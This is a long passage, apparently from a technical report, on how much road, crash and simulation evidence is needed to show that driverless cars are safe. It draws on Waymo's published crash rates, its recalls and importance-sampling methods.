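The formula gives the right distance only if the system stays the same, the test driving resembles the intended use, failures are independent, and the testers count every failure.

A test record, like a service record, supports claims only about the software version that produced it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) sets the same condition. A fleet of 3,000 robotaxis that receives a retrained network every three months covers about 94 million miles with each version. If nobody dies in that time, the company can claim at 95 per cent confidence that this version's rate is below 3.2 deaths per 100 million miles, about three times the human rate. Companies running road tests constantly face the question of whether they have to restart the count after every fix.

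An unrepresentative test measures the wrong rate, and running it longer makes the company more confident in that wrong rate. A car might have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on clear roads and 10 on snow. If the company tests it only on clear roads, it will appear twice as safe as a human driver. But if a tenth of its miles in service are on snow, its true rate is 1.45, which is worse than the human rate of 1.

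The human benchmark also has to match the type of vehicle being tested. The human fatality rate of 1.09 includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile as road users overall. Leaving them out lowers the human rate, so a robotaxi would need more test miles to show that it is as safe.

Each death-free mile provides less evidence of safety when failures are dependent. Suppose a storm or faulty map update tends to cause three deaths at once. For a given death rate, such events happen a third as often as single deaths would, so ruling out a rate of one death per 85 million miles takes 765 million death-free miles rather than 255 million. An assessor rarely knows how strong the dependence is, so *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) develops a cautious method for tests that may be correlated.

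If failures go uncounted, a test can seem long enough when it isn't. Testers who notice only half of the failures need twice as many miles. A death will rarely go unnoticed, but a company may be tempted to exclude it. Suppose a fleet drives 300 million miles with one death, and the company excludes the death because engineers have since corrected the cause. The record then appears to meet the requirement of 255 million miles with no deaths, but the requirement with one death is 403 million.

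### Using evidence from before the road test

Before companies put a car on public roads, they review its design, test its parts and run it in simulation. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence in its prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update those probabilities as the car drives more miles.

Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible fatality rate. If they choose a mathematically convenient prior instead, it introduces beliefs they do not hold, and when the data include few or no deaths, that prior can determine the conclusion. In conservative Bayesian inference, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the result from the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs.

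Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the RAND problem. Their assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the car meets an engineering goal $\varepsilon$ of $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$ deaths per mile, a hundred times better than human drivers. The assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure that the car at least matches the human rate, $p = 1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. If no deaths occur, the least favourable prior puts all of the assessor's confidence exactly at the goal and all of the doubt just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to detect. After $n$ miles, the assessor can be at least this confident:

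$$\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10 and 90 per cent prior confidence, and the formula supplies the others:

| Prior confidence that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Death-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 699 million |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

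Strong prior confidence cuts the required test to a quarter of the 275 million miles that RAND calculated. But an assessor who starts at 95 per cent confidence needs no road test, so the safety argument depends mostly on where the prior confidence comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems that contain no learned components, and from the history of similar systems that passed similar checks. Driverless cars have little such history. A subsystem that stops the car may be easy to verify, but the car must still recognise a pedestrian in time to use it.

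The saving also disappears after a death. With 90 per cent prior confidence and one death, the method requires about 1.6 billion miles to support the claim of matching human drivers, whereas the chi-square formula requires 435 million. The method requires more because the assessor's prior beliefs allow for an almost perfect car. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death in $10^{15}$ miles, to allow for events such as a tyre failing on a motorway. A car that good would almost never be involved in a death, so a single death is strong evidence that the car is not that good. The requirement depends on this lowest rate, which nobody can measure, and would fall to about 0.9 billion miles if the rate were one in $10^{12}$.

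The method can also give credit for miles driven with an earlier version or in another city. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the assessor was 90 per cent confident beforehand that it met its safety goal. If the assessor is certain that version B is no worse than A, B needs no miles of its own. At 99 per cent certainty B needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent about 170 million, which is more than A needed. B can need more because the assessor's confidence that A met its goal does not transfer to B, and the belief that B is probably no worse than A is weaker.

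One of the researchers behind this work cautioned again, in a December 2025 message to a safety mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on the confidence beforehand.

Another way to use outside knowledge is to break an accident into steps and test each one separately. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that must stop for objects on a straight road and have less than one collision per 100,000 km. The car meets this target if it encounters fewer than one object per 100 km and misses fewer than one in 1,000 of them. Showing that miss rate at 97.5 per cent confidence takes about 3,700 objects without a miss. Encountering that many by chance would take 370,000 km, so splitting up the problem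 does not reduce the driving by itself. Testers can reduce it by placing objects in front of the car, but the results support the safety claim only if those objects are as hard to detect as the ones on actual roads.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Testers can also count injuries or crashes, which are more frequent than deaths. For 2013, Kalra and Paddock give 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury is enough to show that the car matches the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a crash is enough for the crash rate. Showing a 20 per cent improvement takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes, distances that a large fleet can drive.

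Reporting matters more with these measures. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 25 per cent of injuries and 60 per cent of crashes go unreported. If a robotaxi company reports every crash, however minor, while human drivers report only some, the robotaxis will look less safe than they are.

Bishop's (2016) reply to the RAND study, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, argues that crashes may be a better measure than fatalities. Seat belts and air bags prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. If crashes are the measure, a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could provide the evidence in a year.

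This reply is valid only if the same share of crashes will be fatal. In the figures for human drivers, there is one death for every 174 reported crashes. Seat belts will still protect passengers equally well in a given kind of crash, but the kinds of crash may change. A computer that never gets distracted might avoid most low-speed collisions in queues. But if it occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian, it may not brake at all, whereas a person who notices the pedestrian late usually brakes before impact. A fleet with half as many crashes, each three times as likely to kill, would cause 50 per cent more deaths.

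Checking the assumption against the fleet's own record takes as many miles as counting crashes was supposed to avoid. To show at 95 per cent confidence that no more than one crash in 174 is fatal, a company needs about 520 crashes without a death, which would take 275 million miles at the human crash rate. If the fleet crashes half as often, the share of crashes that are fatal can be twice as high without raising the death rate per mile. The company then needs only 260 crashes without a death, but these still take 275 million miles.

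A company can learn more from each crash by recording the impact speed, the angle and who was hit, which indicate the danger much better than whether someone happened to die. It can also count serious injuries, which are rarer than crashes but closer to deaths in severity. Counting a more frequent event generally shortens the test but makes the inference from that event to deaths more uncertain. Disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automation, are the most frequent of these events and the least certain guide to deaths, and Zhao and colleagues advise against basing safety decisions on their trend. A low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only as far as the company can show that its cars' worst crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers.

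## What road records show and what they leave open

The best field evidence for driverless cars comes from Waymo, which publishes its mileage and crashes so that outsiders can check its results. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is nearly the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a test without deaths, and more than enough to measure injury crashes.

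### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas. It leaves out freeways and counts crashes regardless of who caused them.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

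At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, but the published figures imply that they had three. Three crashes are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but luck is unlikely to explain the difference. A fleet that averaged nine such crashes over this distance would have three or fewer only about 2 per cent of the time, and even nine would be 84 per cent below the human rate.

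The improvement varies with the type of crash. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7. Rear-end collisions with injuries fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

These percentages depend on the human benchmark, which Waymo builds in four steps:

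1. It takes police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. When two human drivers collide, both vehicles belong to the human population, but when a robotaxi and a human driver collide, only one vehicle belongs to the fleet. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A comparison with the lower figure would make a robotaxi that was exactly as safe as human drivers look about three quarters worse.
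3. It raises the human injury rate, because people do not report an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes to the police.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, since dense districts usually have more crashes per mile.

Without the third step, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 per cent lower. Waymo does not apply this correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the comparison probably understates its advantage on those measures. The benchmark is weighted by district but not by time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so a fleet that drives more at night than private drivers do faces a higher risk than the benchmark reflects.

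Robotaxis are also newer than most cars on the road, and new cars have better safety equipment. An insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, addressed this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than those cars, and 92 per cent fewer than cars of all ages. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although the Waymo figure is based on only two claims.

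Empty cars are a more serious complication because they have no occupants to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) studied crashes of several companies' driverless cars and found that 52 per cent of the cars were empty. Someone was injured in 28 per cent of the driverless crashes and 66 per cent of the human ones. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the 28 per cent to 44, so empty cars accounted for about 42 per cent of the gap in injury rates per crash. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes are down by the same 82 per cent as its injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall injury rate, which depends far more on how often the cars crash than on who is inside.

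Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, because police data leave out such vehicles too. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison omits the crash. The rule applies equally to robotaxis and human drivers, but it would hide the difference if robotaxis caused such crashes more often.

### An independent count and the missing mileage

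The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reached a similar result with a different method in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published in July. Researchers reviewed the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22 per cent of 736 crashes met that standard. Researchers always counted a crash if an airbag deployed, but a passenger's complaint of pain was not enough if the passenger left the scene.

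Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same places. Their injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. The agreement is reassuring because the researchers used their own criteria for counting crashes, although they still relied on Waymo's reports and mileage.

The IIHS results varied widely between cities. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only begun limited service in 2024. The Austin sample was too small to show a benefit or a harm. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. This is much better evidence, but it covers a different kind of crash.

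Other companies' safety can't be measured this way because they must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox. Ten crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on whether the vehicles drove 100 million miles or 1 million.

Jang compares the kinds of crash the cars have, which doesn't require the missing mileage. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars ran into the vehicle ahead only about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle ran into them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. The pattern remained when Jang excluded the largest operator, but the estimate became much less precise. The pattern suggests that driverless cars rarely cause the rear-end crashes they are in, but a company whose cars crashed ten times as often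 could have the same pattern.

The federal data can also mislead anyone making such comparisons. Waymo enters "None" as the driver type for a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies, and may mistake the result for a sample of the industry.

### What the record implies about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. It includes deaths in the category "serious injury or worse", which contains three crashes, so at most three crashes were fatal. That count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" until it obtains the police report.

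The formula for required mileage gives the highest fatal crash rate that remains plausible in each case:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The US death rate has been between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles in recent years. If all three crashes were fatal, Waymo's observed death rate would be about the national average, despite its 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes. If none were fatal, the record would be barely enough to support a claim that Waymo matches human drivers.

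The national figure is only a rough comparison because it includes rural roads, freeways and motorcycles. A fair benchmark would use fatal crashes on the same city streets, and Waymo has published one for future use. The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, but the road record is not yet enough to confirm it.

### The next version, city and type of road

Waymo combines the miles driven under all its software releases, as researchers usually do when they study emergency braking or other safety features. The combined record shows how the cars have performed so far, but someone deciding whether to release an update wants to know how the next version will perform. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper on insuring these cars, treats each release as a sudden change in risk.

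A large fleet can build a new record quickly. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 92 million miles in its four longest-served areas, so a release that stays in service for two months covers about 30 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have about 113 injury crashes and Waymo's cars would average 20. Two months of driving could therefore be enough to show that each new release beats the human benchmark by a wide margin.

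Comparing a release with its predecessor is much harder. If an update raised the number of injury crashes by a quarter, the fleet would average 25 instead of 20, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. If it doubled the number of serious crashes, the average would rise from about 0.3 to 0.7, and the fleet would probably still have none. The company would have to catch either problem before release, with the tests and reviews that make up its safety case.

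The evidence that performance carries over to new cities is better, though incomplete. Injury rates for human drivers vary more than threefold across Waymo's areas, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates range only from 0.52 to 0.86. A system that had learned only one city's streets would be unlikely to do so well in five.

But none of the five gets much snow, as Waymo acknowledges, so an insurer setting a price for Boston in January would have little evidence to use. Five cities is also a small number from which to predict a sixth. The insurance model estimates how much weight to give each city's own record against the average of all cities. On 116 million miles in four cities, the weights were between 0.12 and 0.46, so even the best-documented city's estimate depended mostly on the others. The model can also give more weight to similar cities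 than to dissimilar ones, but it would take about twelve cities to detect the benefit.

The comparison covers surface streets but not freeways, so the 95 per cent reduction is not direct evidence of how the same car behaves at freeway speed when workers have closed a lane.

### Fly-fix-fly and the school buses

Companies improve their cars partly through fly-fix-fly, which means operating the system, repairing each problem that appears and operating it again. This works better for a robotaxi fleet than for human drivers, because one correction can reach thousands of cars within days, whereas a person who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving. It becomes a pitfall when a company argues that its car is safe because engineers have fixed every known failure. That argument holds only if the engineers found the right cause of each failure, repaired it fully and broke nothing else.

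US drivers must stop for a school bus while its red lights flash or its stop arm is out. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this feature did not conflict with stopping for school buses until the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software classified some cars that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while the bus was still loading children.

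Waymo noticed a rise in such events in October, decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault but no collisions, so the fault did not show up in crash statistics.

In mid-November, a company in Waymo's position could have made a persuasive case for disregarding the earlier violations, because its engineers had identified the cause, validated the repair and updated every car. Koopman and colleagues call this the discounted failure pitfall, in which a company removes a failure from the record because it believes it has fixed the cause. The company may be right, but it needs separate evidence from after the fix to show that.

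On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus whose lights were flashing and stop arms were out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, shows that this dangerous outcome can also result from a remote assistant's error, which a correction to the priority-vehicle feature could not have prevented. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, but Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that Waymo's cars have performed far worse than human drivers at this task.

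On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency opened it because most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). NHTSA has not found that the fix failed, and it keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

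The agency's observation shows that the fix did not end the problem, but it does not show that the violations became more frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and the query came almost a year after that. Most of the incidents could fall in the longer period even if the rate had dropped sharply.

Waymo's reply deserves some weight for the same reason. The company received 12 citations in about seven weeks in the autumn of 2025, so none between March and early November would be a marked improvement, even allowing for the summer holidays. This assumes the cars met as many school buses as before and that schools and police looked for violations just as carefully. Counting encounters would be more informative than counting citations. To show at 95 per cent confidence that its cars pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses, Waymo would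 need about 3,000 encounters in a row without a violation. It would have to start counting after the latest relevant fix and restart after any update that changed how the cars interpret other vehicles, as the August release did.

### Closed freeway lanes and correlated failures

Waymo's repairs for freeway driving followed a similar course in 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both.

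Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. The measures it had introduced after the Phoenix events had not prevented the Bay Area events, in which the cars entered by a different path.

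The dates also show how failures cluster. Thousands of cars run the same software, so a situation that one car can't handle will probably cause the next car to fail too. Seven human drivers are less likely to make the same mistake in the same place on the same day, unless the road itself is confusing.

This clustering makes a record less informative than the number of events suggests. If the thirteen dated events had been independent, their true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about half to 1.7 times the number observed. But they happened on only three days. If each day counts as one event, the true average number of such days could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to three times the number observed. An analyst who examined the record on 10 April would have found none of the thirteen events.

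Weather can also act as a shared trigger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of Waymo cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road. One storm can flood many lanes in a city within an hour, after months in which no car encountered a flooded lane. Millions of dry miles between storms provide almost no evidence of how the cars will behave in that hour. A company can reduce the risk sooner by withdrawing its cars when heavy rain is forecast than by waiting for each car to reach the water.

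### Edge cases and the heavy tail

Engineers often call surprises like these edge cases, even though some, such as stopped school buses in term time, are common. Rarity alone does not make a situation an edge case either. A fallen tree needs no special design attention if the car stops for any large obstacle. Calling every surprise an edge case makes a common weakness sound like bad luck and suggests that the list of surprises will soon end.

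Whether the list ends depends on how the risk is distributed. Imagine a car that fails in 100,000 different situations, or triggers, each of which it meets once in 10 billion miles on average. Its failure rate per mile is

$$100{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{100{,}000}$$

Every trigger is extraordinarily rare, yet the car fails once per 100,000 miles. This is a heavy tail: very many kinds of rare event together make up a large share of the risk. A second car with only ten triggers, each met once in a million miles, fails exactly as often. The two respond very differently to fly-fix-fly:

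| | 100,000 rare triggers | 10 common triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 10 million miles | About 100 | About 100 |
| Kinds of failure among them | Almost all different | Each kind about 10 times |
| Risk removed by fixing every kind seen | 0.1% | Practically all |

After 10 million miles and 100 perfect repairs, the first car still fails once per 100,100 miles. To halve its risk, the company would have to find and fix 50,000 triggers, which would take about 6.9 billion miles of driving, or 25 times the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Throughout that time, the engineers could truthfully report that no repaired failure had recurred.

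The table suggests checking how many failures are repeats of known kinds. If most are, repairs are likely to prevent future failures. If almost every failure is new, most of the risk probably comes from situations nobody has met. The share of failures whose kind has occurred only once is a rough estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate. But a company needs a sensible way to decide which failures are the same kind. The Phoenix and Bay Area events are the same kind if both are described as "drove into a construction zone", but different kinds if they are described as "missed a ramp closure sign" and "drove between cones".

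There are good reasons to be less pessimistic than the example. It assumes that each repair removes one trigger, but a network retrained on construction workers may also get better at recognising firefighters and cyclists in bright jackets. A general rule, such as slowing down whenever the scene is confusing, could deal with thousands of triggers that nobody has listed. The heavy tail also does not undermine a crash rate that has already been measured. Waymo's count of injury crashes includes those in any rare situations its cars met over 271 million miles, and the count is low. The tail mainly casts doubt on predictions that repairs will keep lowering the rate, or that a fleet ten times larger will avoid a disaster too rare to have happened yet.

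### What a safety driver hides

Before companies remove the driver, they test with a safety driver, who supervises the car and takes over when needed. This protects the public, but the crash record then reflects the car and the person together, much as the Therac-20's safe record reflected both its software and its interlocks. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened under supervision, and the researchers rightly left them out of the driverless rate.

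If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its safety driver catches 99 per cent of them, the pair crash once per 100,000 miles. Without the driver, the car would crash a hundred times as often. Suppose the software then improves until it makes a dangerous mistake only every 10,000 miles. A driver who has watched the car behave well for weeks may pay less attention and catch only 90 per cent, and the pair would still crash once per 100,000 miles. The crash record is the same before and after a tenfold improvement, so the company cannot use it to judge whether the car is ready to drive alone. Monotony makes this lapse in attention a realistic assumption, and IIHS warns of the same monotony in ordinary cars that steer themselves while a driver supervises.

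Disengagements, the occasions when the safety driver takes over, are an unreliable measure of the hidden mistakes because they depend on the driver's judgement as well as the car's. A cautious driver takes over before it is clear whether the car would have coped, and an inattentive one misses mistakes that happen to cause no harm. The disengagement rate also falls if the company moves its tests from a city centre to quiet suburbs. It falls too if the company tells its drivers to wait a little longer before intervening, even though this makes the testing more dangerous.

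The total also gives equal weight to very different events. A takeover because the car is waiting too long at a junction counts as much as one that stops the car from hitting a child. A company could cut its disengagement rate by 90 per cent by eliminating hesitations, without fixing any dangerous mistakes.

Disengagements are valuable when engineers investigate each one. They can work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over and how badly it might have ended, and they can look for dangerous mistakes that the driver did not notice. They usually do this in a simulator, so the result depends on how accurately the simulator models the behaviour of the car and the people around it.

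Waymo's rider-only cars have no one at the wheel, but they can request help from remote assistants when a scene is confusing, so the company's 271 million rider-only miles were driven with human help available. This doesn't weaken the crash figures as long as the service keeps working in the same way. A company that enlarged its fleet tenfold without enough trained assistants, or lost its mobile connection across a city, would be operating a different system from the one that produced the record.

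## Arguing from simulation

In a simulation argument, a company runs its driving software in a virtual world and uses the results as evidence that the real car is safe. Nobody gets hurt in a virtual crash, and engineers can create a rare situation as often as they like instead of waiting for one. In February, Waymo (2026) reported that it had driven billions of miles in simulation.

A claim about how often the car will fail in use needs four premises:

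1. The simulator matches reality wherever a difference could change the result.
2. The scenarios cover what the car will meet.
3. The weight of each scenario matches how often it occurs on real roads.
4. The results carry over to the version that the company releases.

Simulation results are easier to carry over to a new release than a road record, because engineers can rerun every scenario on the new software. But the simulated software has to match the released software in timing as well as in code. When Bloomfield and colleagues ran a simulation of their golf cart, the computer simulated only about 57 seconds of driving per minute of real time. The lag built up and varied between runs, so they could not assume that a different result came from a change in the software.

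### What each kind of simulation can show

| Kind of simulation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of logged drives | How new software perceives and responds to situations from real roads | What happens once the car does something the recorded car did not |
| Designed scenarios | Whether the car copes with a known situation over a range of speeds and distances | Situations that nobody thought of |
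| Adversarial search, in which an algorithm varies a scenario to make the car fail | That a failure exists, and how to reproduce it | How often the failure would occur in traffic |
| Full-stack sensor simulation, which generates the camera and other sensor data | How mistakes in perception affect the driving | Whether the car responds to real sensor data in the same way |

Suppose the recorded car braked for a cyclist and the new version swerves instead. The log contains no images from the car's new position, and the recorded driver behind carries on as if the car had braked. To continue the test, engineers need a closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions change what it senses next and how other people behave. The test then depends on a model of those people as well as on the recording.

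Designed scenarios start from a description in words, such as "a pedestrian hesitates while crossing". Engineers turn it into ranges of values, then into individual test cases. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) distinguishes four levels of abstraction, from functional to concrete. The ranges are easy to cover thoroughly, but they contain only what the description mentioned.

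Some simulations skip the sensors and give the planning software the exact position of every object. This is fast and a fair test of the planner. Such a simulation would not have revealed SMIRK's trouble with construction workers, because the planner would have received their positions whether or not the network recognised them.

### Rare crashes and importance sampling

Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million, so that $p = 10^{-6}$. If engineers simulate $n$ trips drawn at random in their real proportions, they expect $np$ crashes. The relative standard error is $1/\sqrt{np}$, as it is for deaths in a road test, so reducing it to 10 per cent takes 100 crashes, or 100 million simulated trips. To be within 10 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the engineers need about 384 million trips. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (2016) points out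 that the number of trips needed grows without limit as crashes become rarer.

Importance sampling cuts this number. Engineers simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur, then correct for having done so. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ on real roads and $q(x)$ its probability in the tests, and let $A(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Multiplying and dividing by $q(x)$ leaves the crash probability unchanged:

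$$P(\text{crash}) = \sum_x A(x)\,p(x) = \sum_x A(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)$$

Engineers can therefore draw scenarios $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from $q$ and estimate the crash probability as

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The fraction $p/q$ is the likelihood ratio. If a scenario comes up a thousand times more often in the tests than in operation, each crash in it counts as a thousandth of a crash.

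For example, suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes in a tenth of these cases. That again gives one crash per million trips. The engineers put a sharp cut-in into half of their tests, so each crash has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 1/50,000. In 1,900 tests they expect 950 cut-ins and 95 crashes. Multiplying the 95 crashes by their weight and dividing by 1,900 tests gives the same rate of one in a million. The relative error is 10 per cent, the same as after 100 million trips of plain sampling.

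The method depends on the engineers knowing roughly which situations are dangerous. Suppose the car also crashes on one in a million ordinary trips, for a reason unrelated to cut-ins, so that its true crash rate is two in a million. The 1,900 tests include 950 ordinary trips, and the chance that any of them ends in a crash is about one in a thousand. Almost every test campaign will therefore produce an estimate of half the true rate. In the rare campaign that does include such a crash, the crash has a weight of about 2, and the estimate is roughly 500 times the true rate. The estimates would average to the true rate over many campaigns, but a company usually runs only one.

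Choosing $q$ well is the hard part. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) notes that a perfect choice exists but requires knowing the crash probability the engineers are trying to find. Engineers can approximate this choice well for a single cut-in, but *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) still described doing so for complex scenarios as an open problem.

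Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, built simulated traffic from recordings of human driving. They then trained a neural network by trial and error to choose when one of the surrounding cars should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, and with what probability. They discarded every moment at which no crash was near, so that the network learned only from the few informative ones. In their basic highway experiment, this removed 99.8 per cent of the time steps.

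The likelihood ratio of a whole drive is the product of the ratios for every manoeuvre in it. Most of these ratios equal 1 because the other cars behave naturally almost all the time. If the network changed every car's behaviour at every moment, the product would vary so wildly that the estimate would be useless.

Feng and colleagues then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent:

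| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track, virtual traffic | 21 million | 117 |

On the simulated highway, the car crashed about once in 6 million tests in natural traffic and once in 310 tests in trained traffic. After weighting, the two rates agreed. This check was thorough, using 234 million tests in natural traffic, but even that many produced only about 37 crashes.

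They also ran into the problem described above. When they trained the network on drives that it had itself steered towards danger, the simulated cars crashed more and more often, but the weighted crash rate came out too low. They avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule. Someone without a long run in natural traffic for comparison might have taken the rising number of crashes as a sign that the tests were improving.

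### Risk outside the scenario model

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the average matches the result in their simulated natural traffic. Whether it also matches the result on real roads depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

The real crash rate is the sum of two parts:

$$R = R_{\text{in}} + R_{\text{out}}$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the risk from situations that the scenario model can generate, and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the risk from all others. Simulation estimates only $R_{\text{in}}$. Suppose the true rate is two crashes per million trips and half of that risk lies outside the model. Plain sampling then gives 1.0 ± 0.1 crashes per million trips after 100 million runs and 1.00 ± 0.01 after 10 billion. The extra runs reduce the margin of error, but the estimate stays at half the true rate. Importance sampling doesn't fix this, because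 no choice of $q$ can produce a situation that the simulator cannot generate.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they modelled mainly road geometry and moving objects. These are two of the six layers in a common scheme for describing driving scenarios. The others are road furniture and rules, temporary changes, environmental conditions, and digital information. Waymo's 2026 recalls concerned construction zones, which are temporary changes, and flooded lanes, which are environmental conditions. A simulator limited to road geometry and moving objects could not have produced either, however long it ran.

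A company can add more layers as data become available, and it can estimate how much the scenario model is missing by checking how many incidents in a real sample the model could have generated. If the model could have produced only 20 out of 40, about half the risk is probably outside it. The check takes little effort, but a company can learn little from it about incidents too rare to be in the sample.

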